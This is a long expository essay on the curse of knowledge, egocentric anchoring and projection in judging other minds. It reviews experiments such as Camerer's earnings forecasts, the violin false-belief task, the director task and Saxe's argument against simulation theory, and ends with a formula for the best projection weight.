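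The evidence that trading halved the bias is weaker than the evidence for the bias itself. The difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies, and Camerer and colleagues did not randomly assign students to trade or to estimate alone. The traders came from a different university and had taken part in market experiments before. The researchers attribute the improvement to the less biased traders, who tended to know they were less biased and traded more actively. But these traders made only about 56% of the bids, offers and acceptances, which seems too small a majority to halve the bias.

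Camerer and colleagues also asked 31 more Chicago students to estimate the first group's predictions without showing them the 1980 earnings. Their estimates scattered evenly around the first group's actual predictions, which makes it clear that the extra information caused the bias.

The report on Diamond Shamrock suggests how knowledge can mislead. The company earned $3.37 a share in 1979. The report mentioned that an acquisition had reduced this figure by about 30 cents and would have less effect in 1980. A trader who knows that the company earned $3.66 in 1980 will notice this remark at once, and may suppose that everyone added the 30 cents back. To a reader who does not know the 1980 figure, the remark is one detail among many.

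The curse can also make markets work better. The owner of a used car with a fault that buyers cannot see could charge the full price. If she overestimates how much they suspect, she will ask for less, and the price will be closer to what the car is worth.

### Paying for harmful information

If knowledge spoils people's predictions, they would do better to avoid it. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, tested whether people realise this. (This Weber is Roberto, not the Martin Weber of the 1989 paper.)

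In their first experiment, 14 students tried to solve a puzzle that required insight, and 99 others predicted how long a solver would take. The solvers averaged 422 seconds, counting the eight who ran out of time as taking the full ten minutes. Predictors who had not seen the solution guessed 281 seconds, while those who had seen it guessed 216 and earned slightly less money. Another 53 students could tie their own pay to that of either kind of predictor, and 33 chose one who had seen the solution. That majority could be due to chance, but the 53 students also expected the informed predictors to earn more on average, $3.43 compared with $2.77.

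In a second experiment, 66 students watched clips that alternated between two nearly identical pictures. In one clip, a helicopter's shadow disappeared. Only 20% of those who had to find the difference themselves succeeded. Before learning the answer, students guessed on average that 30% of their uninformed classmates would spot the difference, but when the instructions included the answer, they guessed 58%. For one clip, each student could give up 50 cents to open an envelope containing the answer. The 19 who did so guessed on average that 55% of their classmates would see the difference, and they earned nothing for their predictions. Those who left the envelope sealed guessed 35% and earned an average of $1.49.

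The price itself may have suggested to some students that the information was worth having. In a third experiment, experience did make students less willing to pay, but slowly. Over six rounds, 59 students chose whose guess from the second experiment would determine their pay, and paid ten cents if they picked someone who had known the answer. The share who paid peaked at 37% in the second round. From the third round on, students learned the true percentage after each choice, and by the last round the share had fallen to 19%.

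It is reasonable to think that information generally helps, even when predicting what others know. Loewenstein and colleagues cite earlier research in which learning the answers to trivia questions often improved people's predictions. A surprising answer is a sign that few others will know it. But seeing the solution to a puzzle makes predictions worse, because the solution immediately looks obvious.

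### The tapping study

The most famous demonstration of the curse of knowledge comes from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral research at Stanford. *Tappers and Listeners*, from The Pastor's Workshop, describes how "tappers" picked a song from a list of 25 well-known ones, such as "Happy Birthday to You", and tapped its rhythm on a table for a listener to identify. Listeners recognised three of the 120 songs (2.5%). According to Gizmodo, the tappers had expected them to recognise about half.

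A tapper can hardly avoid hearing the tune in her head, while the listener hears only knocks, but knowing the tune may not account for all of the 47-point gap between prediction and result. People often underestimate the difficulty of a task even when they have no special knowledge. In the puzzle experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues, predictors who had seen the solution guessed 206 seconds too low, and those who had not guessed 141 seconds too low. Both groups may have guessed low partly out of caution, since anyone who guessed too high earned nothing. To measure how much the curse contributed to the tappers' error, one would have to subtract the error of people who made the same prediction without knowing the song.

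### The displaced violin

Small children have trouble understanding that other people can hold false beliefs. In the standard test, a character puts a toy in one place and leaves, and someone else moves it. Many three-year-olds say the character will look for the toy in its new place. Adults almost never make this mistake outright. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom thought a milder version might show up if adults had to answer in percentages, and they tested this in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007).

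Their 155 participants, all Yale undergraduates, read about a girl called Vicki who puts her violin in a blue container and goes out to play. Her sister Denise moves the violin and then rearranges the containers, so that the red one stands where the blue one was. One group read that Denise had moved the violin "to another container", another that she had moved it to the red container, and a third that she had moved it to the purple one. All of them estimated the chances that Vicki would look first in each container. Abutto (2023), in *Replication of study 'The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs'*, gives the full set of averages:

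| Where participants thought the violin was | Blue (where Vicki left it) | Red (in the blue one's old place) | Purple | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 71% | 23% | 2% | 3% |
| Red container | 59% | 34% | 3% | 4% |
| Purple container | 73% | 19% | 6% | 3% |

Vicki knows the same things in every version, so the three rows should match. But participants who knew that the violin was in the red container rated that container 11 points higher than those who did not know where the violin was. Knowing that it was in the purple container made no significant difference. Birch and Bloom concluded that knowledge biases adults only when they can find a reason for the other person to act in line with it. Vicki might go to the red container out of habit, because it stands where she left her violin.

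With only about 50 people in each group, these figures were imprecise. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the test in seven experiments with a total of 3,074 people. In six of the seven, people who knew the violin was in the red container gave that container a higher rating than people who did not, but the difference was significant in only two. Combining all seven, they estimated the effect at *d* = 0.20, compared with 0.47 in the original study. The red container's average rating across the seven experiments was about 26% among those who knew and 21% among those who did not. The other half of the original result did not replicate. Participants who knew where the violin was gave the blue container about the same rating as those who did not, so their knowledge did not noticeably weaken their understanding of what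 Vicki believed.

Smaller replications are consistent with this. Bridgers and Frank tested 225 people in *Replication of 'The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning about False Beliefs'* and found no significant effect. Abutto tested 374 and didn't find one either. When Abutto pooled these two studies with the original and one other replication, the overall effect was a rise of about 5 points in the red container's rating. Researchers have also given the story to language models, including GPT-5 (*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

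The effect in adults therefore seems real but small when a story makes clear who saw what. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt doubt that it matters much in everyday life, and they are probably right about this kind of judgment. But their doubt does not extend to judgments of how easily other people will find an answer. In the picture experiment, learning the answer raised people's estimates by 28 points.

### Inhibition and fluency

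One explanation of the curse is a failure of inhibition. On this view, a person who knows where the violin is has to suppress that knowledge while she thinks about Vicki, and she does so only partly. The "quarantine" that simulation theorists describe would fail in the same way. Psychologists study a similar difficulty in conversation using the director task, in which a listener must disregard objects that the speaker cannot see. Young children, who are worse at inhibiting responses in general, also show a stronger curse, which fits this explanation. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt put comparable effects in three- and four-year-olds at 0.59 and 0.55. However, older children have also learned more about what other people are likely to know, so the age difference does not establish that inhibition is the cause.

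The other explanation is *fluency*, the ease with which something comes to mind. The answer to a question comes quickly to a person who knows it, and she mistakes this ease for a sign that the question is easy. She can make this mistake without directly assuming that others know what she knows.

The two accounts make different predictions about someone who finds a question familiar but does not know the answer. The first account predicts no bias, because she has nothing to inhibit. Birch and colleagues tested this in 2017 by showing students some questions without the answers. These students later gave higher estimates of how many of their peers would know the answers than students who had not seen the questions before, so familiarity alone was enough to produce the error.

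Fluency also explains why the curse depends so much on the kind of question. Someone who has just learned a surprising piece of trivia has as much knowledge to set aside as someone who has just seen the solution to a puzzle, but only the solution feels obvious and reliably misleads. Practice should have a similar effect. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study by Pamela Hinds (1999) in which experts at using a telephone headset were worse than people with moderate experience at predicting how long novices would need to learn it.

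Neither account fully explains the responses of Fischhoff's students or the Diamond Shamrock report. In both cases, knowing the outcome changed how people interpreted the other evidence. Fischhoff thought that people absorb an outcome into everything else they know about an event, so quickly that they do not notice. If so, suppressing their knowledge of the outcome would not be enough, because the facts it made important would still seem important. These processes can occur together. Inhibition may well account for the error of a few points in the violin task, but fluency and reinterpretation better explain the large errors.

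### Why the error runs one way

A person cannot project information she does not have. For example, a student who has never seen a company's 1980 earnings cannot be biased toward them when she guesses what someone else predicted.

She can still project her own forecast onto someone who knows more, but the law of iterated expectations also implies that this is the right thing to do:

E[E(X | I₁) | I₀] = E(X | I₀)

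Suppose she expects earnings of $3.40 and wants to guess the figure that a better-informed person has in mind. That figure may be $4.00 or $2.80, but if her forecast makes good use of what she knows, she has no reason to expect it to be higher or lower than her own, so her best guess is $3.40. She may be badly wrong about any one company, but her errors will tend to cancel out over many companies. Moving a guess toward one's own answer is therefore correct when the other person knows more, though it is a mistake when they know less.

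Birch and Bloom found this asymmetry in children aged three to five in their study *Children Are Cursed*. As Birch describes it, the children saw pairs of new toys, each with something special inside. A puppet called Percy had played with one toy in each pair before. Children who knew what was inside a toy tended to overestimate what Percy knew, but children who didn't know did not assume that Percy was ignorant too.

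Adults can, however, project their own failures. In the picture experiment, 13 of the 66 students found the difference without help, and they guessed on average that 63% of their classmates would find it too. The students who missed it guessed 22%. Each group was generalising from its own result, which is the false consensus effect applied to ability, and by Dawes's argument neither guess was unreasonable. That argument does not justify the 58% guessed by the students who learned the answer from their instructions, since reading an answer is no evidence that anyone can find it. Those who missed the difference came close to the true figure of 20% because most of their classmates missed it too. If the difference had been easy to see, the same reasoning would have made their guess too low.

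## Egocentric anchoring: starting from oneself and adjusting too little

*Egocentric anchoring* is a proposed process that could produce two patterns in people's answers, the false consensus effect and the curse of knowledge. In this process, a person guessing what someone else thinks starts from her own view and adjusts it toward the other person's, but by too little.

The idea comes from research on numbers. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggested that people often estimate a quantity by starting from a number they already have in mind, the *anchor*, and moving away from it. For example, most Americans do not know when George Washington became president, but they can start from 1776 and guess a somewhat later year. Epley, Keysar and colleagues, in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004), proposed that people treat their own view of a situation in the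 same way:

1. The judge begins with how things seem to her. If she has no reason to think they seem different to the other person, she stops there and assumes he agrees.
2. If she knows of a difference, such as a fact he has not heard, she moves some distance away from her own view.
3. She considers whether he could plausibly hold the view she has reached.
4. If not, she moves further and checks again. As soon as an answer seems plausible, she stops.

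The last step makes the adjustment too small. Several answers usually seem plausible, and a judge who starts from her own view reaches the nearest one first. Suppose two students both think that anywhere from 40% to 60% of their peers would wear a sandwich board. The student who would wear it starts near 100% and stops at 60%, while the student who would refuse starts near zero and stops at 40%. Their estimates differ by 20 points even though they agree about what is plausible.

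Krueger and Clement thought that people project onto others automatically. In Epley and colleagues' model, people also start from their own view automatically, but adjusting away from it is slow and takes effort, so the error should grow when people are rushed and shrink when they try harder. Epley and colleagues did not expect people to use this process in every case. A logger who wonders what an environmentalist thinks will probably consult a stereotype of environmentalists, and people may remember what a close friend believes.

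The model also implies that people who have adjusted for another person's perspective will think they have already allowed for the difference between them, so they are likely to blame the other person for any disagreement that remains. A teacher who has simplified her lecture and still finds the class lost may conclude that her students are lazy.

### Five experiments

Epley and colleagues tested the model in five experiments, three of which used ambiguous messages. In one story, Tom goes to see a comedian recommended by a friend, then leaves a message for another friend, Steve, saying that Steve has to see the man to believe how hilarious he is. Some participants read that Tom loved the show, and others that he hated it. Steve doesn't know what Tom thought of the show, and the recording is the same in both versions, so participants should predict the same reaction from Steve whichever version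 they read.

In the first experiment, 70 students at the University of Chicago heard twelve such messages. Thirty said whether Tom meant to be sarcastic, and the other 40 said whether the listener would think so. Epley and colleagues scored "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0 and "no" as −1. Judgments of what Tom meant averaged 0.61 after a bad experience and −0.52 after a good one, a difference of 1.13. Predictions of how the listener would take it averaged 0.34 and −0.27, a difference of 0.61. The projection weight was about 0.54 when it should have been 0, so the students had allowed for the listener's ignorance only about half as much as they should have.

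Students who averaged their own view and the listener's would produce the same result, so this experiment does not show that anyone adjusted step by step. The second experiment tested whether adjustment takes time. Ninety-six students answered yes or no when asked whether listeners would hear sarcasm. Students who had three seconds to answer predicted sarcasm for 66% of messages after a bad experience and 28% after a good one. Students told to take their time predicted it for 50% and 45%. The hurried students also took longer to answer that the listener would understand the message differently from them (1,013 milliseconds) than that he would understand it the same way (820 milliseconds).

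The remaining difference of 5 points among the unhurried students was not statistically significant. This supports the claim that correction takes time, but it fits less well with the claim that people usually correct too little. Epley and colleagues suggest that telling students to respond at leisure encouraged them to adjust more than people normally do. The bias was substantial in the first experiment, where nobody mentioned pace.

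The third experiment offered some participants a reward for accuracy. Epley and colleagues stopped 61 students outside a dining hall at the University of British Columbia, told them which of two cups held Coca-Cola and which held Pepsi, and had them taste both. About four in five believed they could taste the difference. All the students then estimated what percentage of people would identify the drinks correctly without being told which was which. In an earlier test, half of 32 such people had done so, the rate expected from guessing. Students with no reward at stake estimated 64.8%, while those competing for a $50 gift certificate estimated 54.4%.

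The prize clearly changed the answers, but perhaps not by making people adjust further. A student who thinks harder may realise that guessing between two cups gives 50% and go straight to that figure. Epley and colleagues also did not ask anyone to make the estimate without knowing which drink was which, so it is unclear how much of the original error came from that knowledge. Egocentric errors can also persist despite rewards. Camerer and colleagues paid their traders for accurate estimates and still found a curse of knowledge, and Engelmann and Strobel's students showed a false consensus effect even with 15 euros on offer.

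In the fourth experiment, Epley and colleagues tried to change how readily people accepted the first values they considered. Earlier research had found that people accept a proposition more readily while nodding than while shaking their heads. Fifty-three Cornell students, who thought they were testing headphones, heard part of Queen's "Another One Bites the Dust" played backward. The researchers told about half of them to listen for the words "It's fun to smoke marijuana"; 88% of this group heard the words, and none of the others did. All the students then learned that some people hear the phrase. While nodding or shaking their heads, they estimated how many of 100 students who hadn't been told about the phrase would hear it.

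If nodding makes people stop adjusting sooner, it should raise the estimates of informed students, who start high and adjust down, and lower those of uninformed students, who start low and adjust up. Informed students estimated 55% while nodding and 44% while shaking their heads, and uninformed students estimated 16% and 28%. This pattern fits the model's prediction, but it was barely statistically significant, and neither difference was significant on its own. It is the weakest of the five results, with about 13 students in each group.

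The fifth experiment tested the stopping rule directly. Seventy-eight Harvard students read ten ambiguous emails from Tom. Half estimated what percentage of uninformed readers would think each email sincere. The other half gave the lowest and highest percentages that seemed plausible.

| What students knew of Tom's experience | Time limit | Average estimate | Average plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
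| It was bad | None | 60.8% | 59.3% to 73.2% |
| It was good | None | 78.1% | 64.1% to 78.3% |
| It was bad | 3 seconds | 44.3% | 58.6% to 73.1% |
| It was good | 3 seconds | 83.1% | 65.0% to 78.2% |

Without a time limit, the students' average estimates were almost exactly at the ends of the ranges nearest to their own interpretations. If the students had only given their own view too much weight, their estimates should have been near the middle, because the same weighting would have shifted both ends of the range. This is the best evidence that people stop at the first plausible value.

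The hurried estimates, however, fell outside the ranges. Epley and colleagues think that people in a hurry accept values they would otherwise reject. But the estimates and the ranges came from different students, and time pressure affected only the estimates. Epley and colleagues also suggest that the two groups may have been thinking about the question in quite different ways. That possibility makes it less certain what the match in the unhurried groups means.

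People's descriptions of their own thinking offer some support for the model. In an earlier study by Gilovich and colleagues, students wore a T-shirt with an embarrassing picture, such as one of the rapper Vanilla Ice, and estimated how many people in the room could identify the person pictured. Of these students, 73% said they had considered another number before answering, and 72% of those said it was higher.

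Recent research casts doubt on the general theory of adjustment from which the model comes. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, ran four preregistered studies with 898 people and found no sign that people under time pressure gave estimates closer to the anchor. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint that was either twice or half the true length. Estimates were 1,567 kilometres higher after the high hints than after the low ones, but a two-minute limit did not significantly increase this difference.

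These studies are only indirect evidence about egocentric anchoring, because the researchers supplied the anchors, and Epley and colleagues had argued that people do not adjust from numbers someone else gives them. In the river study, people with a time limit also reported feeling no more hurried than people without one. Röseler and colleagues mention one study closer to social judgment, in which Yik and colleagues (2019) had people infer story characters' feelings, and time pressure did strengthen the effect of the anchor.

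### The director task

Boaz Keysar, one of the researchers behind the anchoring model, had already studied egocentric errors in conversation. In the *director task*, a participant and a "director" sit on opposite sides of an upright grid of compartments, and the director tells the participant where to move the objects in it. Some compartments are closed on the director's side. Suppose the participant can see three candles, but the director cannot see the smallest. If the director asks for "the small candle", he must mean the medium-sized one, because it is the smaller of the two he can see.

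Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, gave this task to 20 people while tracking their eye movements. The director was an assistant following a script, though participants believed he was another volunteer. Participants reached for the hidden object in 23% of the trials in which it fitted the instruction, correcting themselves in time in 6% and moving it in 17%. They never reached for a hidden object that did not fit, such as a toy monkey. They also took about 1.4 seconds longer to settle on the right object when the hidden one fitted the instruction than when it did not.

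Because some participants might have lost track of which objects the director could see, Keysar and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 40 people put the objects in the closed compartments themselves. These participants still reached for the hidden object in 20% of trials. The researchers concluded that listeners sometimes interpret words from their own point of view and use their knowledge of the speaker's view to correct the result. Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003) argued more broadly in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* that adults do not reliably use their understanding of other minds to interpret what people do.

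Paula Rubio-Fernández objects that the task may instead measure selective attention, the ability to focus on some things and ignore others. A listener can do the task perfectly by ignoring the closed compartments, without thinking about the director's mind. Conversely, a listener who knows exactly what the director can see may still be distracted by a small candle when she hears "small candle". In *The director task* (2016), Rubio-Fernández also points out that the situation is artificial. In ordinary life people can talk about things they cannot see, but in the director task the listener has to assume that the director talks only about things he can see.

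Rubio-Fernández tested the objection with 21 pairs of students at University College London. In each pair, a director and a follower looked at grids of four cells on separate screens. One cell was grey and held an object on the follower's screen, but both students understood that it was empty on the director's. Halfway through, Rubio-Fernández secretly changed the director's grids so that the director could also see the object in the follower's grey cell. A director who now saw two fish would ask for "the orange fish", although as far as the follower knew, the director could see only one. A follower who was thinking about the director's knowledge might wonder why the director had mentioned the colour.

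Sixteen of the 21 followers became suspicious. Of the other five, four said they had tried to ignore the grey cell. These four had failed to notice what the director knew, yet the usual measures of the task would have rated them best at taking her perspective, because the hidden object distracted them least. The suspicious followers looked at the hidden object more and more as the second half went on because they were thinking about the director. Eye movements toward a hidden object are therefore poor evidence that a listener has forgotten the speaker's point of view.

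Rubio-Fernández's experiment is less informative about the reaching errors because, with only four cells, nobody clicked on a wrong object. Other studies have compared the director with something that has no mind, and their results conflict. Santiesteban and colleagues (2015) found that people performed about equally well when a picture of a camera replaced the picture of a director. Apperly and colleagues (2010) found that people had more trouble with a pictured director than with an arbitrary rule to ignore the same objects. Rubio-Fernández doubts both comparisons, because a picture of a person has no point of view either.

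The director's script may also have contributed to the errors. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* compared scripted with unscripted speakers and concluded that the critical instructions in Keysar's experiments were uncooperative. A listener who trusts the speaker to be helpful has less reason to check what the speaker can see, so the mistake may come from a sensible habit.

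Reaching for the hidden candle is a projection error only if the listener thought, even briefly, that the director meant that candle. If the candle merely caught her attention, she made no judgment about the director, and the error only looks like projection. We can't tell from the reaching rates which explanation is right, but they do show that people who know what someone else can see may fail to act on that knowledge.

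### Anchoring or contamination

Dale Barr, who worked with Keysar on the director task, proposed a rival to the anchoring account in 2003. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky's summary in *Self-Anchoring* (2007), people cannot keep their own knowledge out of their picture of another mind, and then cannot fully correct for its influence.

In the anchoring account, a judge starts with her own answer and then considers the other person's situation. In the contamination account, she may start with the other person's situation, but her own view influences her judgment throughout. The results on time pressure and rewards fit both accounts, since correcting for that influence would also take time and effort.

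One detail of the director task favours contamination. In the second experiment, during the five seconds before the critical instruction, participants looked at objects the director could see more often than at hidden ones (0.18 times on average, compared with 0.05). They seem to have been preparing for him to name something he could see. Once he spoke, the hidden objects still drew their attention. A listener who starts from her own view and only later considers the director's should not have prepared this way. Keysar and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments could not show whether knowing the speaker's view partly influences the early search or doesn't influence it at all.

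The emails experiment favours anchoring, because if people's own knowledge simply leaked into their estimates, there would be no obvious reason for the estimates to stop at the edge of the plausible range. The two accounts may apply to different tasks. Someone estimating a percentage has time to consider one figure after another, but a listener following an instruction has to act within a second or two.

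Barr and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*, point out that in most research on listening, the listener knows everything the speaker knows and something more. This is the situation that produces the curse of knowledge. In many real conversations, each person knows something the other does not, and researchers can learn little about these from the director task.

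### Evidence from response times

If people judge someone else by starting from their own answer and adjusting it in steps, they should take longer when the two answers are further apart. Tamir and Mitchell (2013) tested this in three studies in *Anchoring and adjustment during social inferences*. Participants reported their own attitudes and judged those of a person who was either similar or dissimilar to them. They took longer when the two answers differed more, but only when they judged a similar person.

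Later work has extended this result but made its limits less clear. *Testing the similarity-projection hypothesis using the reaction time paradigm* found the same pattern in two studies, but in a third it also appeared for dissimilar people. After eight experiments, Wang, Simpson and Todd (2023) concluded in *Egocentric anchoring-and-adjustment underlies social inferences about known others* that people also start from themselves and adjust when judging people they already know, where Epley and colleagues had expected this less often. *We Readily Anchor Upon Others* concludes that people can also start from someone close to them who resembles the target more than they do, though starting from themselves is easier.

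Slow answers do not prove that people adjust in steps, however. Decision Neuro Lab's *Applying the DDM* questions this inference using the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence for two options until one of them reaches a threshold. Suppose a man is choosing a film for a friend, and both his own taste and his knowledge of hers affect the choice from the start. Evidence builds up quickly if the two agree but more slowly if they conflict, because they partly cancel out. He then takes longer to choose, even though he never settles on his own favourite and then moves away from it. Deciding between these explanations would require a more exact version of the anchoring model. The same laboratory notes in an appendix on model comparison that psychologists often describe the anchoring model too loosely to show how to implement it computationally.

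The restriction to similar people can also be explained without anchoring. If a judge believes someone is like her, an answer very different from her own will surprise her, and she may pause to check it. Her belief about the other person would then slow her down, whatever her starting point was.

The evidence is also weaker for desires than for knowledge. In a gift-giving task, participants received indirect information about the recipient's taste, then chose a colour for the present from a continuous range. Their choices were not biased toward their own favourite colour, though they took longer when the recipient's preferences differed from theirs. The delay is compatible with anchoring, but if participants did start from their own taste, they adjusted far enough. Adjusting may be easier for desires because people have a lifetime's practice in noticing that others like different things.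 Two-year-olds can reason correctly about someone whose desires differ from their own, at least a year before they can do so about beliefs.

### Saxe's argument from error

In *Against simulation* (2005), the cognitive scientist Rebecca Saxe uses mistakes about other minds to argue against simulation. She begins with a physics problem in which people draw the path of a rubber ring from the end of a spiral waterslide to the pool below. Many draw a curve, as if the ring would keep turning in the air, and almost nobody draws a curve in the opposite direction. Someone who sent a toy ring down a scale model of the slide might make mistakes too, but those mistakes would fall on both sides of the right answer. A consistent bias in one direction suggests that people are relying on a false theory of motion.

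Saxe applied the same reasoning to minds:

1. A person who predicts others purely by simulation uses her own mind as a working model. She needs no beliefs about how minds work.
2. Her mind works much as theirs do, so the model itself is sound. Any mistakes must come from random slips or from wrong inputs, such as a fact the other person does not know.
3. People make systematic mistakes about what others believe and how they reason, and these mistakes match people's general ideas about minds.
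4. Random slips would not be systematic, and simulation does not explain why the inputs should be wrong in just these ways.
5. People must therefore be using a theory of how minds work.

One of her examples is an experiment by Ted Ruffman (1996). A child and an adult see a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. Someone moves a bead from the round dish into a bag, and only the child knows that it is green. When asked what colour the adult thinks it is, most children say red. If they were projecting their own knowledge, they would say green, and if they simulated the adult accurately, they would say that he doesn't know. "Red" makes sense if they believe that people who don't know something always get it wrong.

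Adults have mistaken theories too. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich (1999) asked husbands and wives how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriages, and how their spouses would answer. People claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but they expected their spouses to claim more credit and less blame. If they had been projecting, they would have expected their spouses to be as fair as they were. Saxe thinks people more often overestimate how rational others are, which is why famous experiments on obedience and conformity surprise them.

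Alvin Goldman responds to this kind of argument in *Simulating Minds* (2006). He argues that egocentric errors are what we should expect from imperfect simulation, because a simulator who fails to "quarantine" her own beliefs and desires lets some of them influence her prediction.

This is a good reply about the curse of knowledge, but Saxe had already agreed that simulation can easily explain that case by wrong inputs. Most of her examples were errors in other directions, and leaking cannot explain why a child who knows the bead is green answers "red".

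Simulation has a better defence for the obedience experiments. A person who imagines being in one has no stern experimenter standing over her, so she leaves out the pressure that made people obey. Her inputs would then be wrong in a predictable way, which is what Saxe said simulation could not explain. This defence seems harder to apply to the married couples. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* argues that simulation can account for adults who are too generous or too cynical about other people's reasoning, and for children's mistakes about false beliefs.

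Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, who first used the argument from error against simulation, later withdrew part of it. They came to think that accurate predictions probably come from simulation and inaccurate ones from something else. Saxe rejects this division because people would be unlikely to rely on a theory of minds that was not usually right. A correct prediction is therefore no better evidence for simulation than for theory.

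The errors can rule out the theory that people judge beliefs purely by simulation. Some neuroscientists had favoured such a theory after the discovery of mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same. *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think* (Saxe, 2009) describes a man who finds his gym closed and only then remembers that it is a national holiday. No observer could see him forget the holiday, and he felt nothing when he forgot it, so it is hard to see how anyone could attribute the lapse to him just by mirroring his actions or feelings.

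The errors cannot rule out a mixture of theory and simulation, which Goldman himself defended. Saxe accepts that such a mixture could explain all her examples, but says it gives up the simplicity that made simulation attractive. Epley and colleagues' model also combines the two. People start from their own view, which resembles simulation, and then adjust using their beliefs about how people differ. Those beliefs can make the adjustment too large as well as too small. The child who answers "red" has allowed for the adult's ignorance but adjusted too far, because she misunderstands what ignorance does.

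## When projection helps and when its error grows

Whether people anchor on their own view or it contaminates their judgment throughout, a judge's prediction ends up between her own answer and the answer her other evidence suggests. A more general version of Camerer and colleagues' formula for the curse of knowledge describes both cases:

*p* = *w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × *b*

Here *p* is the prediction, *s* is the predictor's own answer, *b* is her estimate from everything else she knows about the target, and *w* is the projection weight. Suppose a woman gives a film 80 points out of 100 and wants to predict her brother's rating. Her only other evidence is the film's average rating of 50. With a projection weight of 0.3, she predicts 59.

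Subtracting the true answer, *t*, gives her error:

*p* − *t* = *w* × (*s* − *t*) + (1 − *w*) × (*b* − *t*)

The first term comes from her own answer and the second from her other evidence. If she ignored her own opinion, she would guess 50. If her brother dislikes the film and gives it 40, the terms are 12 and 7, so projecting hurts her: her guess is 19 points too high instead of 10. If he likes it and gives it 65, the terms are 4.5 and −10.5, which partly cancel, so projecting helps her and her guess is 6 points too low instead of 15.

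If *b* is unbiased (right on average), the second term averages to zero and only the first remains. With a fixed weight, the average error is then proportional to the difference between judge and target. At a weight of 0.3, a difference of 10 points produces an average error of 3 points, and a difference of 60 produces an average error of 18.

The second term can also produce mistakes that only look like projection, such as mistakes caused by a false picture of philosophers. If two judges have different opinions but the same other evidence, that evidence cancels out, and their predictions differ by *w* times the difference between their own answers.

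### The best weight

How much the woman should project depends on how closely her tastes and her brother's go together. Suppose a researcher collects ratings of the film from many pairs of siblings. The ratings average 50, both siblings' ratings are equally spread out, and the correlation between them, *r*, is 0.3. (A correlation of 0 means that one sibling's rating says nothing about the other's, and 1 means that it settles the matter.) If *m* is the average, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is:

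*m* + *r* × (*s* − *m*)

For a woman who gave the film 80, this is 50 + 0.3 × 30, or 59. The formula is the weighted average again, with *m* as the other evidence and *r* as the weight on her own rating. A judge who uses a weight of 0.6 predicts 68, which is 9 points too high on average, and one who ignores her own opinion predicts 50, which is 9 points too low. Any weight between zero and twice the correlation does better than not projecting. Giving one's own answer, a weight of 1, does better than ignoring it only if the correlation is above 0.5.

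Dawes's blue chip fits this formula because two draws from an urn of unknown contents have a correlation of 1/3. If the judge already knows the population's average and the target is a stranger picked at random from that population, the correlation is 0, so the best weight is also 0.

The formula also assumes that the judge knows *m*. Suppose the woman wrongly believes that the film averages 30. With a weight of 0.3, she predicts 45, well below the best answer of 59. A weight of 0.6, which would be twice too large if she knew *m*, brings her prediction to 60, which is almost exactly right.

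Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, asked people to predict the attitudes of their spouse, their average fellow graduate student or the average married American consumer. He then calculated how much weight each person should have put on their own attitudes, given how well they used their other information. Participants already expected a good deal of agreement, but 65% would have been more accurate if they had projected more. They had trouble identifying useful facts about the target and applied them inconsistently, so their own attitudes were often the better guide.

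How often people projected too much depended heavily on the target. It happened with 16% of those predicting their peers, 24% of those predicting their spouses, and 63% of those predicting the average consumer. A graduate student has less in common with the average consumer than with a classmate, so projection that helps in predicting a classmate can hurt in predicting the average consumer. Krueger (2002) likewise concludes that projection generally makes people more accurate about others. His main exception is the "empathy gap", in which the judge and the target are in different states, such as when one is hungry and the other is full.

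### Hunger and one's future self

Economists have studied empathy gaps partly through people's predictions about themselves. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, proposed that people know which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. In their model, a person predicts how much satisfaction, or "utility", something will give her later:

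predicted utility = (1 − α) × true future utility + α × utility given her current tastes

This is the same weighted average, with the person's future self as the target and α as the projection weight. It assumes her other evidence is exactly right, so all her error comes from projection.

Their clearest evidence is a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week. Some chose late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, and others just after lunch. Of those who were hungry and expected to be hungry when the snack arrived, 78% chose something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, compared with 26% of those who were full and expected to be full. If these figures show people's true tastes in each state, 26% of hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full should have picked an unhealthy snack, but 42% did. Similarly, 78% of full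 people choosing for a hungry afternoon should have picked one, but only 56% did. Treating these percentages as the utilities in the model gives weights of about 0.31 and 0.42.

Everyone has been hungry thousands of times, so inexperience cannot explain the error. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that a single fixed weight is too simple. Such a weight implies that someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine will predict her thirsty self and her addicted self equally badly. It also rules out the possibility that full people misjudge hunger more than hungry people misjudge being full.

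### Owners and buyers

People tend to value an object more once they own it, which economists call the *endowment effect*. A researcher can therefore create two groups that value the same object differently by choosing at random who owns it. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000), in *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, gave Cornell University mugs to about half of a group of students. Owners stated the lowest price they would accept for their mug, and the other students stated the highest price they would pay for one. Each group then guessed the other's average price. Sixty-one students took part in the first experiment and 43 in the second.

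| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' lowest selling price | $5.40 | $6.37 |
| Buyers' guess of that price | $4.06 | $4.39 |
| Buyers' highest price | $1.56 | $1.85 |
| Owners' guess of that price | $2.93 | $3.93 |

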